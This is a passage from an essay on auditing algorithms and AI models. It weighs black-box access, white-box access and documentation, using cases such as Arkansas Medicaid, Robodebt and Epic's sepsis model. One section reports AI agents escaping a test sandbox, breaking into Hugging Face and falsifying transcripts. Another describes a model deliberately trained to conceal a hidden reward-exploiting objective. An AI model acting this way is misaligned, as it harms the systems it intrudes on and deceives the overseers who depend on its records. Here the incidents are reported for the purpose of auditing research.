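Casper and colleagues think that documentation and other outside-the-box information improve all other auditing work. Auditors who see internal test results can avoid repeating tests unnecessarily. If they know that an unrepresentative group produced the training data, they have a better idea of which biases to look for. Access to a developer's code can save them weeks of work. A model card offers less detail, and Casper and colleagues treat it as a limited form of outside-the-box access. Because developers worry that auditors will leak their models, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run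 analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

### Querying the system as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs, at minimum, the ability to query the finished model.

Only the finished model provides evidence about the system that people will encounter. The same training data can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness depending on the developers' other choices. The same training procedure or architecture (the network's layout without its weights) can also produce many models. An auditor who has only the training data, training procedure and architecture can spot warning signs but can't establish how the system behaves.

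The warning signs can still be valuable. Around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula early might have made Facebook justify it, but would have had to observe the system to learn how it affected people's feeds.

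Cen and Alur also list practical advantages of queries. Companies reveal less, and auditors can use the same test on different kinds of model, try out situations that haven't happened yet and repeat the test cheaply. The test would work equally well on the three-line loan list. But Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, both of which can matter in court.

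The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is necessary but not always enough, and Casper and colleagues say it isn't enough for rigorous audits. They differ mainly on how much more access auditors should have. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because auditors who have to check many systems can't tailor their methods to each one. That seems right for a city checking hundreds of hiring tools, but much less convincing for audits of a handful of very powerful models.

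Neither paper supports relying on documents alone, as investigators had to do after an incident in July 2026. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

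METR also found that the agents had looked into ways of falsifying their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, and it could not rule out more skillful ones that it had missed. Henry takes the incident as an argument for examining internals, since nobody appears to have done so. Cen and Alur's more modest requirement would also have helped, because with the model available, the investigators could have put it back into similar situations and checked whether it behaved as the transcripts suggested.

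### The search for a hidden objective

Casper and colleagues argue for access to a model's internals mostly on the basis of what it makes possible. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how much different kinds of access help in practice by training a model to have a hidden objective and challenging teams with different access to find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model got its objective. Language models often learn from a reward model, a separate network that scores their answers. The researchers wrote fake documents about an invented Oxford study, claiming that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, while others, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor, could hurt people. They trained a version of Claude on these documents, then trained it further to act on 47 of the preferences and to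 conceal that it was doing so. Noticing chocolate in every recipe was not enough for an auditor to succeed, because the auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting flaws that its training documents attributed to reward models.

Auditors succeeded, some with the help of tools for examining internals, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in this earlier work "crucially relied on training data access". Later experiments with AI agents as auditors help explain why. The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed when those documents were left out of the autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked mostly as an elaborate way to search the training data.

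The researchers reran the task in 2026 with AI agents and their new method of putting activations into words, which they had trained without the fake documents. According to Anthropic, agents with the new tool but no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other ways of examining internals. This is progress because the evidence came from the model rather than from a search of its data, but the success rate was still low. The results also call for caution because the researchers had expanded the marking scheme to credit evidence from internals, which they thought the old scheme undervalued. The tool worked at one layer of the network but did not pick up the idea of reward-model flaws at a later layer. It also did not help the agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

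Searching the training data was still much quicker for an agent that knew where to look. Agents with only the data from the first stage of training, which included the fake documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. The new tool gave them no extra benefit. Agents with the data from every stage did worse because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there.

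*AuditBench* (2026) offers a broader comparison, with 56 models that researchers had given hidden behaviours. An AI agent tried to identify each behaviour using different sets of tools. It did best with black-box tools that use a second model to write many varied prompts, ahead of tools that examine internals. This weakens the case that white-box access leads to much better audits, although the cause may be the current tools rather than the access itself. An auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box method, so the extra access can't make the audit worse unless it wastes the auditor's time.

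### What an examination needs from the records

The most useful examinations so far have combined a model's internals with records of its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the model's activations into words, they found that the activations represented the user's first language as "really" Russian well before the model wrote any Russian. In one case, this representation appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not change the result. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

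They might never have noticed the faulty examples by reading through the training data, because they would not have known what to look for. But without the data, they could only have guessed at the cause and could not have corrected it. An outside auditor with white-box access but no records would have been in the same position.

Examining a model's internals could make the developer's description of how it reaches its answers less important. Developers of large models have never been able to write a good description of this kind. Records of their choices and tests remain just as necessary, and an auditor also needs a record of versions to tell whether the model being examined is the one in use.

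An examination also produces a new document, the auditor's report, and Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit unless auditors report what access they had and which methods they used. The hidden-objective experiment shows how much this can matter. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an auditor finds none using a method that detects such objectives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance falls only to 0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5), or 46%. Ten clean searches would bring it down to about 16% if each had an independent chance of success, but if they all miss the same things, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. If the auditor wrote only "we examined the model's internals and found no hidden objective", that would be accurate in all of these cases, and the regulator couldn't tell which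 one applied.

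## The case that simple systems need documentation just as much

Rudin, who would replace the opaque model, and the researchers who build tools to explain it both treat the complexity of the calculation as the main problem. Other scholars think it rarely is. Governments and companies have harmed hundreds of thousands of people with formulas simple enough to work through by hand, while outsiders didn't know what the formulas were, why officials had chosen them or whether anyone had checked them. On this view, a lender should keep the same records for the three-line loan list as for the neural network.

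### Three sources of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, gives three reasons why people can't tell how an algorithm reached a result. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to read it. Or the algorithm may combine so many inputs, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even experts with full access can't follow it.

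A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because people can't read its code, or because of its scale. Only scale has much to do with the type of model. Idaho officials once refused to disclose a formula for disability funding, saying it was a trade secret, although the state had built the formula itself. A loan applicant who received a lender's list of rules as a page of program code might learn no more from it than from a neural network's weights. A plain-language guide or an expert could explain the code, but neither would make a very large model much easier to understand.

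Cofone's June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* uses almost the same three categories and argues that secrecy does the most damage. His example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predictions, and the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled. According to a lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed, so appeals corrected fewer than two denials in a thousand. The other denials may have been wrong less often, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth could have published how often patients appealed and how often they won without revealing anything about its model, and those rates would have been just as alarming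 if the model had been a simple list of rules.

### Kroll's argument

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that even a system's scale is a choice. Aircraft are very complex, but engineers can guarantee important things about them because they decide early which properties must always hold. For example, if a pilot's control must always move part of the wing, engineers fit several motors in case one fails. A company that applies a learning algorithm to its data without deciding what the result is for has given up the chance to offer such a guarantee, which Kroll calls malpractice.

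Kroll mainly argues that somebody always decides a system is good enough to use, and that outsiders can ask for that person's reasons, good or bad, without understanding the mechanism. He wants policy to make known "the assumptions, choices, and adequacy determinations associated with a system", where an adequacy determination is the judgement that the system is fit for its purpose. He would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the working system does what they wanted. Selbst and Barocas ask for similar records.

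Kroll expects less from explanations of individual decisions. A system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and people tend to trust answers from machines. He also describes a rule that would be easy to read but unfit for use. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers are more likely to repay. The correlation could be strong, but dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants who found out about the rule could dress up to get a loan.

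This argument convincingly shows that every system needs such records, but it doesn't show that every system needs the same amount. Kroll acknowledges that researchers have not settled how to test machine-learning models from the inside, so anyone judging whether an opaque model is adequate has to rely more heavily on records of its behaviour. He may also be too optimistic about what organisations write down. He thinks information about a system's design almost always exists, but also says that poorly documented development is remarkably common.

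### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home the state would fund for elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. That January, the state replaced the nurses' judgement with a formula. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who fought the change, explains how it worked. A nurse asked more than 280 questions and scored many of the answers from 0 for "independent" to 6 for "total dependence". Sixteen pages of rules then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Only about 60 of the answers affected the result. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

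In May 2016 the state found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours of care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the lawyers, reports that some developed bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

The state had the rules but few other records. It admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set each group's hours. The director of the division in charge testified that he didn't understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Recipients got an 18-page report of their assessment. They could use it to challenge a wrong answer, but they couldn't work out how the answers had produced, say, 32 hours a week.

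The errors came to light at a federal trial in October 2016. Brant Fries, who had developed this family of formulas, worked out which group one plaintiff, 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. His result differed from the software's, and a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The software's supplier had installed a version that ignored problems with diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which led to wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

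People still disagree about whether the diabetes omission was a mistake and, if so, what kind. The Markup (2020) describes it as an oversight by the vendor. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) counts it among the assumptions behind the software, separate from the coding errors. Fries denied that it was an error and called the choice between the two versions very marginal, though he thought the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. A record of which version the state had chosen, and why, would have settled the matter.

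A test record would probably have exposed the miscoding. Nurses had been asking the same 280 questions since 2013, so the state could have run the software on old assessments, asked Fries's group to classify the same people, and compared the answers. If the mistake affected 4% of recipients, a random sample of 100 would have had a 98% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Experts at AI Now's workshop also thought testing the outputs at the start could have reduced the harm.

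In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected Jacobs's claim that the state had no ascertainable standards but upheld her claim about notice. The judge found that the state had given her no adequate written explanation for the cut, according to Arkansas Online's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. A programme can therefore have definite rules and still not give people a reason they can use. After the ruling, the state began sending recipients lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment.

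Seven recipients then sued in state court. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. As the Arkansas Department of Human Services recounts, the judge barred the state in May 2018 from using the formula until it properly adopted the rule, because its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change.

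The state then had to publish the rule and let people object to it, which suggests what better documentation might have achieved from the start. Many recipients did object, but Arkansas Online reported that federal officials refused to let nurses decide instead. A legislative committee approved the rule that September, although one legislator told the recipients that it was "not the system we want". Legal Aid's lawyer said the formula gave most people about five hours of care a day, compared with eight before 2016. Proper notice could not change that, because each group's hours depended on how much the state was willing to spend.

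Arkansas replaced the formula in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* calls the new system less technically complex, but the system classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used an even simpler calculation. People on unemployment and similar benefits report their income every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The government took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year. If the fortnightly average was higher than the income a person had reported, and the person couldn't show that the average was wrong, the government demanded money back.

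Suppose a woman has no income for half a year and receives a benefit of 500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns 26,000 by the end of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 a fortnight, so every payment she received was correct. But the system averages her income over the whole year, which gives 1,000 a fortnight and would reduce the benefit by 450, to 50. It therefore calculates that she was overpaid by 450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for 5,850.

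Averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly varies, and many people on these benefits have irregular work. Anyone who saw the rule could have discovered this in a few minutes. To see that the rule was unlawful, they would also have needed to know that the legislation required the government to use people's actual fortnightly income.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned about the problem in 2014, but the proposal that went to ministers left out the warning and didn't mention averaging. When the Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, officials misled the investigators about the legal advice. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, and the department never had the draft finalised. The government conceded this in court in November 2019. By then it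 had wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

Requiring more documentation would have achieved little in this case, because the most important document already existed. If officials had been required to publish the rule and its legal basis, that might have made a large difference, because they would have had to name the law that allowed averaging, and there wasn't one. The Royal Commission recommended something close to this, that departments explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and let independent experts examine the underlying rules and algorithms.

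### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model was a logistic regression, which has a simple form, but Epic didn't publish the formula.

Epic reported that the model had an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold that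 Epic considered reasonable, they got these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A doctor who followed up every alert would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to adjust the threshold and that its customers could see the full formula and information about its accuracy. If so, the model was a black box mainly to independent researchers and patients. But a hospital could not have learned from the formula alone how the model would perform on its own patients, whose illnesses and records might differ from those in Epic's data.

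Reading the formula would have helped with one problem. The news site STAT reported that the inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so the model could raise an alarm about an infection that someone was already treating. A doctor who saw the list of inputs might well have questioned this. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later tested the model using only predictions from before doctors suspected sepsis, and found that it did no better than chance.

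The most useful document would have been a public test record that named the hospitals, defined sepsis and the start of a case, and separated early warnings from late ones. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records first.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what critics of the other three systems would have wanted. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe its project, Smart Check, in MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city wanted a better way to decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which has a readable curve for each input. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which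 can stand in for ethnicity. It also paid for outside reviews, consulted a council of welfare recipients, tested the model for bias and kept extensive records of all this.

The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers gave some training cases more weight to correct this, and in 2023 the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigating. The city abandoned it before the end of the year.

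The city's documents made Smart Check easier to stop, though more documentation would not have saved it. The city had decided beforehand what to measure, so it could see within months, during the pilot, that the model had failed. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for more than four years. The documents were less useful for answering a more basic objection from members of the welfare recipients' council, who opposed the city scoring applicants for signs of fraud at all, however well the model tested.

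### What reading the rules would have shown

Suppose a careful reader had received the rules in each case and nothing else.

| Fault | Visible from the rules alone? | What else the reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas: the software miscoded cerebral palsy | No | The formula as its designers intended it |
| Arkansas: nobody could justify the hours for each group | No | The data behind them |
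| Robodebt: averaging invented debts | Yes | Nothing, if the reader knew how benefits worked |
| Robodebt: averaging was unlawful | No | The legislation |
| Epic: antibiotic orders were an input | Yes | Some knowledge of how doctors treat sepsis |
| Epic: the model missed most cases | No | Patients' records |
| Amsterdam: errors fell unevenly on different groups | No | Results by nationality and gender |

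Reading a rule shows what it does, but judging whether it is lawful, correctly coded and suited to the people it is applied to also requires knowing the legislation, what its designers meant, and who those people are. Amsterdam's scoring model is the clearest example. An official could look up how a second address affected an applicant's score, but nationality was not an input, so none of the model's 15 curves could show that Dutch applicants would get more of the false alarms.

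The cases needed different fixes. Arkansas officials needed to write things down, Australian officials needed to publish what they already knew, and Epic's customers needed tests by someone other than Epic. A law that only required more documentation would have helped most in Arkansas. In Australia, it might have produced more documents that officials didn't publish.

Four well-known failures also can't show that simple systems go wrong as often as opaque ones. People know about these cases partly because courts, journalists, researchers or a public inquiry obtained the relevant information. Similar faults in opaque models may be harder to find and so less likely to become well known.

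### When outsiders get hold of the rules

That possibility gives supporters of readable models a good reply. In Arkansas, one expert needed only one assessment to show that the software was wrong. In Australia, Terry Carney, a law professor on a tribunal that heard benefit appeals, compared the averaging rule with the legislation and ruled in 2017 that an average couldn't prove a debt. He found the fault two years before the government admitted it, though his rulings had little effect on other people's cases because the government didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

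The AI Now Institute recounts how Houston's school district used a vendor's secret formula to judge teachers by their students' test results. The vendor let the teachers' expert examine the formula only under severe restrictions, and the expert found it uninterpretable. The teachers won the right to a trial because the district had not given them meaningful access to the system. But that ruling would not help a teacher find out whether her own score was wrong.

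The Arkansas mistake would probably have been harder to locate in a neural network. A tester could enter the same person's answers with and without cerebral palsy and see whether the hours changed. But in a network, the diagnosis might affect the hours for some people and not for others, depending on their other answers, so 100 unchanged results would leave some doubt about everyone else. In a 16-page set of rules, the tester can look up every place where the diagnosis appears and check what happens there. Readability matters less for measuring how often a model is wrong. The Michigan researchers didn't need Epic's formula to show that it missed most cases of sepsis, because they had the scores and the patients' records.

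The reply holds only if outsiders can get the rules. Legal Aid of Arkansas got them by suing, which its lawyer told the court had taken hundreds of hours. At one point before the ruling, 196 recipients had appealed through the ordinary process and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds with Legal Aid's help. Some of the others may have lost hours of care to the coding mistake without knowing it. A description and test record published at the start would have given recipients some of what Legal Aid obtained, months earlier and without a lawsuit.

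Finding a fault in one place may also do little for people elsewhere. Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need* that each American state designs its own rules for home care, and many adopt a tool that another state uses, according to the AI Now Institute. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) summarises an NBC News report that nearly 900 Nebraskans with developmental disabilities had their daily care funding cut sharply after the state adopted an assessment tool from interRAI, the research group behind the Arkansas formula. The cause may be quite different from the mistakes in Arkansas. Dunker's *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (2026) reported in August that Nebraska had hired consultants to review the tool, but the state was already using it to allocate care.

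## Whether people can use a readable model or a document

The developer of the formula found the faults in Arkansas, and a law professor found those in Australia. Most people who work with a model, or are affected by one, know less and have less time. The arguments for readable models and for documentation both rest on the assumption that these people will judge a system better once they can see how it works or read about it. Researchers have tested that assumption in several experiments, with mixed results.

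### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, recruited in the United States through a website for paid online tasks. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It had either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. The "black box" was therefore a simple model with its weights hidden, not a model too complex to follow.

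In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price estimate. People who could see the weights of a two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people using an eight-input model whose weights were hidden, even though on ordinary apartments people would on average have done better by copying the model.

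The last apartment was an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Anyone who looked at the model's weights could have predicted this error, but people who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and got much the same results. It used prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who could see the weights then did no worse on the odd apartments than the rest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed half of the 800 participants a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.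 Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the price, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

These results cast doubt on Rudin's argument that a judge who could read a model would notice what it leaves out. A judge with a full list of cases may be no more likely to notice than the people pricing apartments. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they used the model's weights to design the three-bathroom apartment, and that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Readability may help someone checking a model for faults before it is used more than it helps someone using it to decide one case after another. The participants were members of the public who received a small fixed fee however well they did, and the model was a weighted sum, so a trained official with a three-line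 rule list might do better.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested a model that was opaque because of its complexity. They surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The school workers used models that predicted whether a pupil would fail the final year, and the property workers used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. The opaque model was a random forest. Some people saw it with a SHAP explanation (a breakdown of how much each input contributed), and others saw it without one. The readable models were a weighted sum, shown with its formula, and a decision tree, shown as a diagram. Each participant used one opaque model and one readable one.

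For each model, participants predicted its output for one pupil or house and named the input that mattered most to the model overall. They did not do significantly better with either kind of model on either task. Among school workers, those using the random forest without SHAP predicted outputs best, while among property workers, those using the random forest with SHAP did. Participants were worst at naming the most important input with the decision tree, because they often picked the question at the top of the diagram or one near the bottom, even though they had information pointing to the right answer. They also rated the readable models as more confusing.

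That information came from a written overview that every participant received, which covered the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and which inputs mattered most. People using the random forest without SHAP had only this overview. The tie therefore suggests that a short document, plus some knowledge of schools or houses, was enough for these two tasks. It doesn't show that people could follow a random forest. A teacher who reads that past failures count heavily can often guess what the model will predict for a pupil who has failed before.

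The tie also may not rule out a modest advantage for readable models. Each comparison had about 160 answers for each kind of model, so if roughly 70% of answers were correct, the difference would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their second question confused people, who saw one pupil or house but had to answer about the model as a whole. They add that nothing was at stake for the teachers, who had no connection with a real pupil.

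### What people say and what they do

People's opinions of a model are a poor guide to how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the two-input model with visible weights than in the hidden eight-input one, but they didn't follow it any more closely.

*PaperTrail* (2026) found a similar gap in a test with 26 people, who used a language model to answer questions about research papers. They did this once with an ordinary interface and once with one that matched each claim in the answer to evidence in the papers. They said they trusted the model less with the second interface, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on its answers, possibly because several participants were short of time and edited little. The test may also have been too small to detect a moderate change.

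According to research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), explanations can make people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions. Making people stop and think before accepting the advice can reduce this, but it takes more effort. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, although citations can also raise trust in claims that the sources barely support.

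*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) identifies three things that affect people's trust in a model: the accuracy its developers report, the accuracy people observe as they use it, and the confidence attached to each prediction. A model card can supply only the first. A loan officer who has watched a model handle fifty applications may trust that experience more than the card, even if the card describes a test on thousands.

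### A datasheet for a flawed dataset

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether documentation helps engineers notice ethical problems. In July 2020, Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops, which wanted a system to detect faces on its security cameras and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 sample photographs, of which 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Boyd gave 11 participants, chosen at random, a datasheet in Gebru and colleagues' format. It disclosed that the data were mostly white and male, and that the people in the photographs may not have agreed to the use of their images.

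The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If the datasheet made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

The recordings are more informative than the totals. Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet, although three complained about its length and looked at something else first. One joked that he didn't care about the answers on confidentiality, but then read that nobody had analysed how the data might affect the people in the photographs and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had already discussed the concerns, but still read it critically. A less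 careful reader might have relied on that assumption and stopped reading, in which case the datasheet would have made a flawed dataset look safer.

All 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one problem by the end of the interview that followed. Three first did so during the general questions, and five only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. These eight apparently knew about such problems but hadn't raised them while working, so a colleague who asked about them at the right moment might have done as much as the datasheet. The problems were also fairly obvious, and Boyd notes that protests after the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news that month. A datasheet might help more with a subtle problem that engineers could not see in the photographs, or it might help less, because they would have to recognise the problem's importance from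 a line of text.

### Reading a model card

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, watched 20 analysts read a real model card for a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The analysts used machine-learning models at work but had no formal training in machine learning. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it classified text in some general way, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who got it right were unsure of their answer.

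Crisan and colleagues then showed the analysts an interactive card. It had a plain summary at the top, explanations of technical terms and warnings about gaps in the information. Analysts could type in their own sentences, see how the model labelled them and check its accuracy for groups of sentences, such as those that mention race. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand. But they had all seen the ordinary card first and were given a demonstration of the new one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice and help. Crisan and colleagues add that much of what people liked, such as the summary and the warnings, would work just as well in an ordinary card.

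Unlike text, the interactive parts let a reader query the model. One analyst liked not having to take the developer's word for how well it worked. This could be particularly useful for an opaque model, but a few sentences typed in by an analyst cover far less than the thousands of cases in a proper test record.

Neither card did much to help analysts think about harm. Only four said that the interactive card's sample sentences on sensitive subjects might start a discussion. One analyst asked how a reader was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical term for a statistical fault, unrelated to discrimination.

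Shorter documents may work better. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card with a longer report covering the same points. The 235 participants were 65 software developers, 65 legal and compliance staff, and 105 members of the public who broadly matched the US population. Each person read a card about one imaginary supermarket system and a report about another. One system recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, the developers and compliance staff wrote an email advising an ethics committee for or against the system, while the public wrote to the company using it, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. In all three groups, people worked faster and wrote better emails with the card.

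Emails scored well if they were specific, took a clear position and used varied arguments about topics such as risks, benefits and data. The card uses much the same headings, which may have helped its readers score well. More importantly, the scoring did not judge whether a recommendation was right, and everyone who wrote an email had a document. The experiment therefore shows that a card helps people argue about a system more than a report does, but not that either document leads to better decisions.

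Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people without technical training understood short model cards better than long ones, but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short version.

### Why developers write so little, and what readers want

Some of what readers ask for is simple. Analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study wanted the card to begin with the model's purpose. One wanted to know where the sentences in the training data came from and who wrote them. The same analyst was sceptical of reports that gave only one measure of performance, suspecting that the developers had picked whichever looked best. The ten experts whom Crisan and colleagues interviewed beforehand wanted to see easily how large each group in the test results was. One of them had been impressed by the model's accuracy for one group until noticing how few examples that group contained.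 All ten doubted that someone without training would understand an ordinary card or know what to do with it.

According to research that Bogucka and colleagues review, the technical details in AI documentation often aren't what regulators and campaign groups need for their decisions, and the documents don't explain clearly what a risk would mean in practice.

Meeting these requests takes time that developers may prefer to spend on other work. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes writing a card from scratch as slow and mentally demanding, and says that developers often give it low priority, especially when they are working fast or have few resources. One of Crisan and colleagues' experts said that cards contain so little because they are hard to write. Researchers have studied the people who write the documents less than the forms they fill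 in. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* makes this point about datasheets and similar forms, and its own evidence comes from interviews with 14 people at one large technology company.

Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 popular models, using the files that developers had published with them. Of these cards, 26 contained no errors, and most of the others had only minor ones. But the language model relied heavily on finding a research paper about each model. Its text differed most from the developers' own in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, which readers can least easily reconstruct from the files. Automatic cards could save developers a lot of routine writing, but they can't include a choice that nobody wrote down. They also remove the reflection that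 Gebru and colleagues hoped datasheets would prompt.

### The comparison that would test the claim

To find out whether documentation matters more for opaque models, researchers would have to give people a document about an opaque model and one about a readable model, and compare how much each document improves their decisions. None of these experiments did that. Boyd's datasheet described data for a model that nobody had built yet. Crisan and colleagues used a single model, and Bogucka and colleagues did not vary how readable the systems were.

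Bell and colleagues came close to testing whether documentation matters more for opaque models. They gave some participants only a document about an opaque model, and gave others the same kind of document and a readable model. But they had no group without a document, so they couldn't measure how much it helped. In the fourth apartment experiment, a warning seems to have helped people who could see the model's weights more than people who couldn't. If the warning counts as a very short document, this is the opposite of what the claim predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because the hidden model was simple and the researchers did not directly compare the two improvements.

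A better experiment could divide loan officers into four groups, two using a readable rule list and two using a neural network. The researchers would pick applications on which both models make the same recommendation, including some wrong ones, so that no group received better advice than another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did much the same with most of their apartments. For each model, one group would also get a one-page test record stating, for example, that the model often wrongly refuses self-employed people. The other group would get one page of general information, because merely having a document might make people trust a model more.

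The main result would be how often loan officers overruled a wrong recommendation. The figures in this table are invented:

| | General information | Test record | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
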